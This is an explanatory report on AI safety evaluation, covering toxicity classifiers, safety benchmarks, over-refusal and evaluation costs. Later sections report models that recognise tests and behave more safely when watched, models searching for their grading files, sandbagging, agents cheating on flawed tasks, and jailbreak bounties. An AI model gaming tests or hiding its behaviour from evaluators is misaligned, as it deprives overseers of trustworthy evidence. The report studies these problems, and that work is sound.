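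The way ratings are combined can greatly change a chatbot's score. Suppose 100 people each rate 100 replies from chatbot A and 100 from chatbot B. With chatbot A, the same 30 people object to every reply and the other 70 object to none. With chatbot B, everyone objects to the same 30 replies and nobody objects to the rest. Both chatbots have 30% of their ratings marked "harmful", but by majority vote chatbot A produces no harmful replies and chatbot B produces 30. If the 30 people who object to chatbot A belong to one religious minority, the majority vote hides the fact that every reply offends them.

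Some disagreement between raters comes from carelessness or confusion, so a report that treats every rating as a sincere opinion will overstate how divided people are. For safety ratings, it is better to remove careless raters by a published rule and keep the disagreement that remains. Anyone who wants a majority score can still calculate it from the individual ratings, which would be lost if only the majority score were kept.

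A developer must still decide how many raters have to object before a reply counts as harmful. The report should state this threshold next to the score, because chatbot A's rate of harmful replies is 0% if the threshold is half the raters and 100% if it is a fifth.

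## What does a toxicity score measure?

Having many people rate each of millions of outputs is too slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a toxicity classifier, a program trained to predict how people would rate a text. The people who labeled its training data still influence every score.

### From comments to a score

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released in 2017 to help websites moderate their comment sections. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes how Jigsaw built it. Crowd workers read comments, including some from discussions among Wikipedia editors, and rated each on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation it came from. Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label per comment and trained a model to predict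 the label from the text. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) reports that Jigsaw trained the 2022 version on 38 million labelled records in 18 languages, with most records in English.

The score, from 0 to 1, represents the likelihood that a reader would find a text toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. A mild insult that everyone notices could therefore score higher than a veiled threat that half of readers miss.

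Even as a likelihood, the score is easy to misread, because the likelihood depends on how common toxic texts are. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw adjusted its scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless. Suppose that 80% of the texts with a score of 0.8 in that dataset are toxic, or odds of 4 to 1. If only one text in 100 is toxic, as on a fairly civil website, the odds drop to 4 to 99, and only about 4% of the texts with that score are toxic.

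Most studies turn the score into a yes or no by choosing a threshold, often 0.5 or 0.7. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024), which used a different classifier on posts by US legislators, set the threshold at 0.82 after checking posts by hand. At that threshold, the classifier labeled 0.8% of the tweets uncivil.

### Scoring a language model

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, used Perspective to test language models. They took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half is the prompt. The model continues it 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time, and Perspective scores every continuation. There are two main results:

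- **Expected maximum toxicity** is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts.
- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

Here is a small example with two prompts and four continuations of each.

| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Highest score | Any at 0.5 or above? |
|---|---|---|---|
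| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.65 | 0.65 | Yes |
| B | 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.35 | No |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.65 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.50, and the toxicity probability is 50%. But only one of the eight continuations reached the threshold, so the toxic fraction is 12.5%. HELM, a suite of benchmarks from Stanford University, uses the toxic fraction as its main measure of toxicity.

Gehman and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-3, which produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the non-toxic ones. The 50% figure, like an attack success rate, depends on the number of attempts. If all the prompts were equally risky, a 2.7% chance of toxicity per continuation would be enough to reach 50% in 25 attempts.

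The researchers also judged 100 of GPT-2's texts themselves and agreed with Perspective on 80%, compared with 88% for 100 documents from the web. Perspective was trained on human comments, so it is not surprising that it did somewhat worse on machine-written text.

The test suits models that simply continue a text, as those of 2020 did. A chatbot trained to answer questions may respond quite differently to half a sentence. Results also depend heavily on the prompts. *GLaM* (2021) reports that when Google tested its GLaM model this way, the toxicity of the continuations closely followed that of the prompts.

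### How Perspective became the standard

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 18 critiqued the tool, 83 compared it with other classifiers, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion, and 29 used it to filter training data.

Jigsaw's Perspective API was free, responded in about a tenth of a second, and was better documented than most such services. By 2021 it was processing 500 million requests a day. Once researchers had built it into RealToxicityPrompts and HELM, others needed it to compare their results with earlier ones. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (January 2026) still used it to score seven models, partly because of its established credibility, while acknowledging evidence of bias.

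Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind and offers no direct help with moving to another.

### Does the score measure toxicity?

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* will probably make someone leave a discussion. But Jigsaw told its raters that a comment was toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave. A rude remark that nobody would leave over meets only the raters' definition, so the model learned a broader concept of toxicity than the public definition describes.

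It is also uncertain whether rudeness makes people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media when researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. And the question doesn't apply when a language model is helping one person write a letter, because that person isn't in a discussion.

The classifier also scores each text without its context. "You're dead" gets the same score whether it is a threat or a joke between friends playing a game. Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, according to a study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, and the published documentation omits this limit. The short continuations in RealToxicityPrompts fit easily, but a chatbot's answer may run to several paragraphs, and its score would then ignore any abuse beyond the limit.

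Perspective does worse when researchers use it to measure a related but different quality, such as incivility. In a 2025 study by Gervais and others, also cited in the survey, its scores for tweets by members of the US Congress never exceeded an F1 of 0.33 at any threshold when compared with human labels for political incivility. A classifier would get the same F1 if it found a third of the uncivil tweets and was right about a third of those it flagged. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021), people saw clear differences in civility between three US news programmes, but Perspective could not reliably tell them apart. Neither result shows that Perspective fails to recognise crude insults, which is closer to its original purpose.

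### Bias against groups and languages

*Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that in August 2017 the sentence "I am a gay woman" scored 0.66 for toxicity and "I am a black woman" scored 0.85. Words for some groups occur often in abusive comments, so the model had learned to treat those words as a sign of abuse. Jigsaw drew up a list of 51 identity terms and added harmless Wikipedia articles containing them to the training data. Rieder and Skop report that this worked well for the chosen terms, but it couldn't help with terms not on the list.

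*Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) found many such terms by analysing tweets from seven countries. "You are a Tamilian!" (a person from a region of southern India) scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. The classifier also missed insults it had not learned. An English sentence containing a strong Hindi insult scored 0.10, while the same sentence with the English equivalent scored 0.97. Jigsaw's 2022 model was trained on Hindi in both its own script and Latin letters, so that gap may have narrowed.

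Adding a language to a toxicity classifier does not guarantee that its scores are comparable across languages. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (*Toxic Bias*, 2023) machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English, and the median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012. Translating Italian tweets hardly changed their scores, so translation itself probably did not cause the drop. On average, a website that removed tweets above a given score would have removed about four times as many in German as in English translation. A chatbot that behaved identically in both languages would therefore score as more toxic in German.

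Hartmann and colleagues list other texts that Perspective flags too often, including African American English, posts about LGBTQ people, and slurs that members of a group use among themselves. Jigsaw did not publish who its raters were, so outsiders can measure these errors but can't tell whether they come from the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments.

### The same text, a different score

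Language changes, so a toxicity classifier needs retraining. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving users a version number to cite, and didn't announce every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored old texts to measure how retraining had changed the scores.

The number of prompts in RealToxicityPrompts that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676 in February 2023, although the text was the same. (The paper calls this a 49% reduction, but its counts work out to 46%.) About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

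The researchers then rescored the outputs of all 37 models in HELM. The toxic fraction changed for 13 of them, which changed the rank of 24 models. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd. HELM was only about six months old, but Perspective had scored its models at different times. Most of the differences in score were small, and the least toxic models stayed near the top, so the ranking still had some value. But a new method for reducing toxicity could appear to beat an older one just because its inventors scored it later.

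Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their models' outputs and to rescore everything they compare on the same date. Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to rescore texts with it. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts, but they can't get a Perspective score for a new model's output.

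### When one tool filters and grades

Many developers filter toxic text out of their training data. Hartmann and colleagues name Google and DeepMind among those that have used Perspective to do this. If a developer also grades the finished model with Perspective, the test can't reveal the filter's mistakes.

Suppose a classifier wrongly gives harmless sentences in a certain dialect a toxicity score of 0.7. One developer removes everything scoring above 0.5 from the training data, and the resulting model rarely writes in the dialect. A second developer keeps those sentences, and that model uses the dialect harmlessly. If the same classifier grades both models, the first looks less toxic, although the only real difference is that it has learned less about the dialect. Conversely, an insult that the classifier doesn't recognise stays in the filtered training data and gets a low score when the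 model repeats it.

Gehman and colleagues used Perspective both to select training text and to score the results. They trained GPT-2 further on web text with low Perspective scores, and its toxicity probability for non-toxic prompts fell from 48% to 23%. Banning a list of offensive words lowered it only to 43%. The extra training probably made the model less abusive, but some of the improvement may come from learning to write text that Perspective scores low.

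Human ratings provide an independent check. In *How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and psychotherapists agreed that replies found by a search for high Perspective scores were more toxic than those found by other methods. The concern about circularity is well founded, but Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how much it distorts results.

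### Better than its rivals, but still poor

The strongest evidence in Perspective's favour comes from a test on ordinary posts. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used random samples totalling 240,000 tweets, drawn from all those posted on a single day, and three people labelled each one. It compared Perspective's "identity attack" score with open classifiers built to detect hate speech. Perspective did better in seven of the eight languages, all except German.

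Perspective still did poorly on the random tweets, where its average precision in English was 10.1%. Average precision is 100% if a classifier ranks every hateful text above every other text. Perspective scored 58.9% on existing research datasets and 95.1% on a set of short sentences written to test hate speech detectors. A random ranking of the tweets would have scored about 1%, because fewer than one in 100 was hateful on average. Most of what Perspective flags can therefore be false alarms, even though it beats chance and most alternatives.

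Perspective's openness also makes it look worse than less open tools. Jigsaw published model descriptions, some of its data and its own bias tests, which made the tool's faults easier to find. Hartmann and colleagues caution that no comparable evidence exists for Perspective's closed competitors.

### What could replace it

There are four main kinds of replacement.

| Replacement | Advantages | Main weaknesses |
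|---|---|---|
| Open classifiers, such as Detoxify | Anyone can keep a copy and run the same version years later | Detoxify learned from Jigsaw's public datasets, covers only seven languages and treats swearing as toxic whatever the intent |
| Moderation services, such as OpenAI's | Free, with support for nearly 40 languages | The categories are fixed, and the company can change the model without changing its name |
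| Guard models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Evaluators can supply their own written policy | Scores depend on the wording of the policy, which researchers may not publish |
| LLM judges | They can read a whole conversation and follow detailed instructions | They usually cost more, and scores depend on the model version and the instructions |

Changing provider is unlikely to remove the old errors. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with five million queries. OpenAI's and Amazon's did slightly better than the others, but all five missed hate expressed in coded language and wrongly flagged posts that argued against hate. A classifier trained on social media may also judge chatbot conversations poorly. Models trained on older datasets did badly on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real requests to chatbots.

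LLM judges are the most promising replacement because they can consider context and apply a stated definition. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) shows how to make such a judge easier to check. It prints the judge's full instructions, which define four levels of incivility, from 0 to 3, and distinguish harsh criticism of a policy from contempt for a person. It also names the exact version of GPT-4.1 that applied them. Tonneau and colleagues found that two small language models were worse than Perspective at detecting hate speech, with average precision of 4.6% and 3.5% on the English tweets, but this is weak evidence about current judges because those models date from 2024 and were small even then.

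For new evaluations, *Bye Bye Perspective API* recommends human labels where possible, and otherwise open-weight models with clear version numbers. Preferring open weights is sensible because a company can withdraw even an exact version of a closed model. Whichever tool evaluators choose, they should check it against human ratings in every language they test.

### Polite harm and harmless rudeness

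Even a perfect toxicity classifier would measure only how a text sounds to a reader, but the harm a text does often depends on something else. A chatbot might write, "I'm so sorry you're feeling unwell. You can safely stop taking your insulin until your appetite returns." The tone is kind, but a person with diabetes who followed the advice could die. A fraudulent email that claims to come from a bank also has to be polite to be convincing.

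Liu and colleagues describe LifeTox, a dataset of advice on everyday problems. It tests for implicit toxicity, which is harm conveyed through euphemism, sarcasm or unstated assumptions. Recognising such harm can require knowledge of the world as well as of language. The classifier could not recognise the harm in the insulin example without information about what insulin does.

Rude text can also be harmless or even useful. A novelist may want a villain who swears, and a teacher may ask why a particular slur is offensive. An answer that quotes the slur to explain it could score as highly as an attack. If a developer trains a model mainly to lower its toxicity score, the model may start to avoid such questions.

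A toxicity score is useful to a company that wants to know whether its customer service assistant insults people. It doesn't measure whether the assistant would help a customer write a fraudulent email. To find that out, the company would have to test which requests the assistant refuses.

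## How is safety beyond toxicity tested?

Most safety benchmarks test a model directly by asking it for something harmful, like a fraudulent email. Their designers list hazards, such as fraud, weapons and self-harm, and write prompts for each. A judge then marks the model's replies. The result is either a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines, or a violation rate, the share of replies that break the rules.

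A model's refusal rate and violation rate need not add up to 100%. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests, refuses 900, gives harmful help with 40, and answers the other 60 with something useless, such as a joke. Its refusal rate is 90% and its violation rate is 4%. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which the judge marked a small model's reply as fulfilling a request for hate speech, although the reply was essentially harmless.

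The list of hazards usually comes from law or company policy. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark on national security and public safety, takes its organised crime category from a US statute and a United Nations convention. According to Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, experts wrote its 1,010 prompts, and each prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions for the judge. These questions depend less on the judge's general impression than a 1-to-5 harm scale would, but an expert has to write them for every prompt.

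### Why the prompts must include harmless ones

Safety benchmarks also need to measure over-refusal, because a model that refused every request would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a process, which means stopping a program, or to tell a novelist how detectives recognise poisoning.

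Suppose model A refuses every request, model B refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers only 60% of harmless ones, and model C refuses 92% of harmful requests and answers 97% of harmless ones. Ranking them only by how many harmful requests they refuse would put A first and C last, although most organisations would want C.

The comparison works only if the harmless requests look like the harmful ones. If they were all about cake recipes, model B might answer every one, and the test would miss its problem. *FORTRESS* pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless version. XSTest, an older benchmark, has 450 prompts. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, it combines harmless prompts that only sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe.

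### HELM Safety

By 2024 there were many safety benchmarks, but developers rarely ran the same ones. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues cite a survey in *HELM Safety* that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate the leading models of March 2024. They also looked for published results from 24 prominent models on five benchmarks. Their table marks only 17 of the 120 combinations of model and benchmark as fully evaluated, and 16 models had no full evaluation on any of the five.

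HELM Safety ran five benchmarks on all 24 models and published the results. The benchmarks were chosen to cover six risks: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.

| Benchmark | What it adds to the suite | Size |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Multiple-choice questions that can reveal social bias | 58,492 questions |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Requests that almost anyone would consider harmful | 100 prompts |
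| HarmBench | Requests designed for testing jailbreaks | 321 prompts |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Attacks from Anthropic's 2022 exercise with crowd workers | 38,961 attacks |
| XSTest | Borderline cases, including harmless ones | 450 prompts |

The benchmarks set very different standards. Kaiyom and colleagues describe SimpleSafetyTests as a rough lower bound, so a bad result would be alarming even though a good one is no great achievement.

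HELM Safety has since reached version 1.17.0 and covers 81 models. Stanford AIMS Lab marks the leaderboard's XSTest and HarmBench results as saturated, meaning that the leading models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, the original test applies 16 attack methods to each request, while the HELM leaderboard sends the request directly and uses a different classifier as judge. A HarmBench score from HELM is therefore mainly evidence of how a model responds to plain requests, and it can't be compared with a score from the original test.

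### AILuminate

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that had already standardised tests of computing speed, addressed the same problem with a larger set of prompts. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) presented a trial version with tests for seven of 13 hazards, and warned readers not to use it to assess real systems. The current version, AILuminate v1.0, covers 12 hazards with more than 24,000 prompts per language.

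MLCommons publishes half of the prompts for practice and keeps the other half secret for the official test. Secrecy keeps the official prompts out of training data, but Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that people may trust a hidden test less. The split is a reasonable compromise, since outsiders can at least see what kind of request the test contains.

MLCommons tuned several open safety classifiers to judge the replies together. The violation rate then determines which of five grades a system receives. Four of the grades depend on a reference system that MLCommons builds from available models. The last column shows the violation rates each grade would cover if the reference system's rate were 2%.

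| Grade | Violating replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Above 6% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | Above 3%, up to 6% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 1% to 3% |
| Very good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | Below 1% |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all replies | Below 0.1% |

A "good" grade therefore means that a system is about as safe as the reference. If the reference is poor, so is a system that gets this grade. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives the same warning and adds that the results are substantially uncertain because of the choice of prompts, the judge's mistakes and variation in a system's replies. The top grade is especially sensitive to the judge's mistakes because it allows fewer than 12 violations on 12,000 prompts. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000 would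 report about 12 violations in a flawless system, which could keep it from getting the top grade.

The grades also count only violations. A chatbot that refused every prompt would be "excellent", so a buyer needs a separate test of over-refusal.

MLCommons also has a draft jailbreak benchmark, which measures how much a system's results worsen when the same hazards are tested with adversarial prompts. While the benchmark is in development, MLCommons focuses on open-weight models and does not name them in its report.

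### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, includes over-refusal in its score. It has five components: four public tests (FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA) and the company's own adversarial test, AA-Safety-Adversarial. The index covered 56 models at launch.

The index averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it complies with harmless requests about the same type of harm. It gives refusal more weight because the harms are serious.

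The weight makes a large difference. If refusing harmful requests counted twice as much as answering harmless ones in a weighted average, model C, which refuses 92% and answers 97%, would score (2 × 92 + 97) / 3 ≈ 94, and model B would score 83. Model A, which refuses everything, would still score 67, slightly more than a model that refuses half of the harmful requests and answers 99% of the harmless ones. Whether that order is right is a judgment about how much harm a refusal prevents and how much the lost help was worth. A hospital and a children's app might well disagree, and both would do better to look at the two rates separately.

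Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters the developer has installed. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without any safety classifiers. It aims to reproduce what a motivated attacker would face, and someone who downloads a model can leave out the filters. But this compares closed models with any filters they have to open-weight models with none. A bank that adds its own filter to an open-weight model may have a safer system than you would expect from the model's score.

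The score may instead be too favourable to open-weight models when the attacker is determined, since anyone with a copy of the model can train it further. Fraser and colleagues cite an experiment in which cheap training on harmful examples cut the refusal rate for unsafe instructions from 100% to about 1%.

The index starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use: offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends so much on context, but plans to add them later. The list came from a taxonomy developed with NVIDIA, Microsoft and other companies, which identified the harms that concerned them most.

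Starting with clear cases makes the judge's work easier and the scores easier to defend. But it also means a high score doesn't cover many of the problems a company using a chatbot would face.

### Harms that the suites miss

Bias is hard to test with one prompt at a time. If a chatbot advises a loan applicant to ask for less money, the reply may look sensible. The bias appears only when an applicant with a different name and the same finances gets different advice. MLCommons excludes bias from AILuminate because testing for it requires a longer context or repeated interactions. HELM Safety includes bias, but tests it with multiple-choice questions about short scenarios, and a chatbot's answers to these may not resemble the advice it gives in ordinary use.

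Safety on contested topics is also hard to measure, because reasonable people can disagree about whether a summary of the abortion debate is fair. A violation rate would therefore depend on whose view the designers adopted.

AILuminate tests only single messages. When Cisco compared 15 models, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time in single messages and 24.7% in conversations. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 18.1% and 73.4%. Some harms can also occur without an attacker or a forbidden request. For example, a lonely user might come to rely on a chatbot over several weeks, even though each reply could pass the test on its own.

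Safety tests also have a gap around vulnerable users. The trial version of AILuminate had prompts for typical, malicious and vulnerable users, but MLCommons acknowledges that its prompts are artificial and don't come from real malicious or vulnerable people. The same answer to an ordinary question about calories can be harmless for most people but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Neither the model nor the judge can detect this risk unless the conversation reveals the disorder.

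Most testing is still in English. AILuminate added French in February 2025, with over 24,000 prompts in the same 12 categories, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). Chinese and Hindi are in development. Translating an English set is rarely enough, because insults, scams and taboos differ between countries. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes how the consortium chose Tattle Civic Tech, an organisation in India, to produce Hindi prompts about hate and sex-related crimes because the consortium's main suppliers had relied on machine translation and a layperson's knowledge. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that safety test results vary with the language, the evaluation method and whether the model handles text or images.

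Refusal tests cover what a model writes, but an agent can also do harm through its tools. Artificial Analysis introduces its index with recent incidents in which models pursued a goal persistently and caused harmful side effects. The first version of the index doesn't test for this, though Artificial Analysis plans to test for malicious tool calls later. A refusal test could hardly detect the behaviour in these incidents, because the user's request was harmless. Gray Swan's cheating test covers some of it, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs across 25 scenarios.

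### Repeating the same benchmark

Fraser and colleagues examined how much randomness in a model's replies affects a safety score. They used SORRY-Bench, which has 440 harmful requests in 44 categories, and measured a model's harmfulness as the share of requests it fulfilled. A small language model judged the replies.

The study tested two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, and copies of them fine-tuned for the study. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt it to a particular job. Here the examples were 14,624 ordinary questions and answers from one of two public collections, and none were about safety.

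When the researchers ran the benchmark five times on the same model, the scores varied enough that an unusually high or low score from one run could have changed their interpretation. Scores varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals.

They then repeated the fine-tuning itself five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance events such as the order of the examples. The largest gap was between two copies of Llama that scored 0.73 and 0.82, a difference of about 40 out of 440 requests, though most people would consider the two models identical. A researcher who had trained only one copy with a new safety method and one without it could easily have credited the method with an improvement of that size.

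Fine-tuning on either collection of harmless examples made both models substantially more harmful, an effect larger than this noise. The increase was much smaller when Llama trained on its own answers to the same questions, so the content of the answers seems to matter more than the process of fine-tuning. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents therefore can't rely on the developer's safety score and has to test the adapted version.

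Raising the temperature, which makes replies more random, increased the average score for the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. Published benchmarks have used temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0, so scores with the same name may also differ in this setting. Both models in the study are small, and a large commercial model might vary less. Even so, running a benchmark several times and publishing the range is worth the effort to avoid drawing the wrong conclusion.

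### What safety scores have in common

A repeatable score may still measure something other than safety. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, studied eight safety benchmarks and 192 models with a method that designers of school exams use. In its simplest form, each model has an ability θ and each prompt a difficulty *z*, and the chance that the model responds correctly is

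*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *z*)).

The chance is 50% if ability equals difficulty and 88% if ability is two units higher. A program estimates the abilities and difficulties from the results, and it can give each model several abilities if one doesn't fit the results well enough.

Three factors explained most of the differences between models on eight benchmarks: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. The eight benchmarks therefore provide much less than eight independent pieces of evidence. If five of them mainly measured strictness, a plain average of all eight would mostly rank models by how readily they refuse.

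The method can also help audit individual models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used it to detect simple forms of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and to tell when a company had changed the model behind a service.

Safety scores may also rise because models become more capable in general. A model that knows more facts can score higher on a truthfulness test, and one with better reading comprehension can do better on BBQ's questions without being less biased elsewhere. A developer could then present ordinary progress as progress on safety. But capability is also part of safety. A model has to understand what a disguised request is for before it can refuse it, and medical knowledge helps it avoid giving dangerous advice. It is therefore more useful to compare models of similar capability. If one is much safer than the other, general capability is unlikely to be the reason.

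### Models that recognise a test

A safety test would have little value if models behaved more safely when they noticed they were being tested. Researchers usually measure this awareness, called evaluation awareness, by counting how often a model mentions that it may be in a test in the reasoning it writes before answering.

Published rates of evaluation awareness vary widely. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also reports that some models searched for the files that would grade them. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the US level within a few months. In one case, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its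 reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

According to Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise as many and mention them less often, so the lower rate is not necessarily reassuring.

Models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being in a test, and decreased when they added awareness. A test that models recognise would then make them look safer than they are. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, also conclude that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

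Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction when they compared six models in safety tests and in real use, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real situations. The tests were long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond.

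Hsu and Arnesen attribute the gap to models misjudging what a test is for. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. For example, an agent that thinks a test measures only whether it finishes the task might ignore a warning that it would respect in real work. To check this explanation, the researchers changed the instructions. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, while telling it a wrong one lowered it.

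In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The result may still fit OpenAI's explanation, because the added line also hints at what the test measures.

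The experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, covers a single task and a single line picked because it seemed the most telling. But Fable 5.2 also almost never cheated on nearly all the other traps in the same set, and then cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flaw in its scoring. A model's good behaviour in obvious traps is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves on tasks that aren't traps.

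One way around the problem is to use material that doesn't look like a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that takes recent conversations between users and a released model, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue each conversation from its opening. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists such simulations alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. Simulation should give a much better estimate of how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. But it requires a large store of private conversations, which outside testers seldom have, and past conversations won't include forms of misuse that nobody has tried yet.

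## What do these evaluations cost, and how much can machines take over?

Most of the methods described so far need people to write attacks, read outputs or try out the model. Their time is usually the largest expense, so it limits how much of this testing a model gets.

### A worked budget

Suppose a company wants to know how many of 500 chatbot replies break its harm policy. It has five people judge each reply, which makes 2,500 ratings. At two minutes per rating, the work takes about 83 hours and costs $1,667 at a wage of $20 an hour. If 25 raters each judge 100 replies after an hour of paid training, the training adds $500. A recruitment platform's 25% fee brings the total to about $2,700.

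An LLM judge reads the policy, the request and the reply, which might total 1,500 tokens, and writes a 300-token assessment. At $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, 500 assessments cost $7.50.

| Who judges the 500 replies | Working time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five lay raters per reply | 83 hours, plus 25 of training | $2,700 |
| Five specialists per reply, at ten minutes and $150 an hour | 417 hours | $62,500 |
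| An LLM judge, once per reply | None | $7.50 |
| An LLM judge, five times per reply | None | $37.50 |
| An LLM judge once per reply, and five lay raters for 100 of the replies | 17 hours, plus 5 of training | $550 |

The times, wages and prices are assumptions, but the gap is so wide that changing them hardly matters. A judge ten times as expensive would still cost less than 3% of what lay raters cost. The totals leave out writing the policy and testing the judge's instructions, which could easily take someone a week.

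The cost gap grows with every new model. A company that tests 20 versions of its chatbot a year would pay $54,000 for lay raters and $150 for the judge. The combination in the last row would cost $11,000, because people would have to check the judge's error rate for each version. That rate can change from one system to the next.

### Experts, prizes and calendar time

For some tests, the shortage of qualified people matters more than their wages. In 2023, Anthropic reported spending more than 150 hours over six months with leading biosecurity experts, and estimated that testing a model in a specialised field takes experts at least 100 hours. At $150 an hour, 150 hours would cost $22,500, which a large developer can easily afford. But few people know enough about dangerous pathogens to do the work, and the developer has to trust them with whatever they find.

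A bounty costs the organiser little if nobody wins, because the participants work unpaid. Nobody won Anthropic's 2025 bounty, which offered a prize of up to $15,000 and attracted an estimated 3,000 hours of work. At $50 an hour, that work would have cost $150,000. But skilled people may stop taking part if the prizes become too hard to win.

Prizes have become harder to win as safeguards have improved. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of Anthropic's figures, describes a bounty for breaking biological safeguards in which testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. In a cybersecurity test, two teams of outside experts spent over 225 hours and sent more than 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

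Evaluation also takes calendar time. Attackers can spend weeks or months on a released model, but according to 智东西, Anthropic thinks a developer has only hours or days to test a model before release. A seven-week bounty doesn't fit that schedule, however many people take part.

### Compute and secure handling

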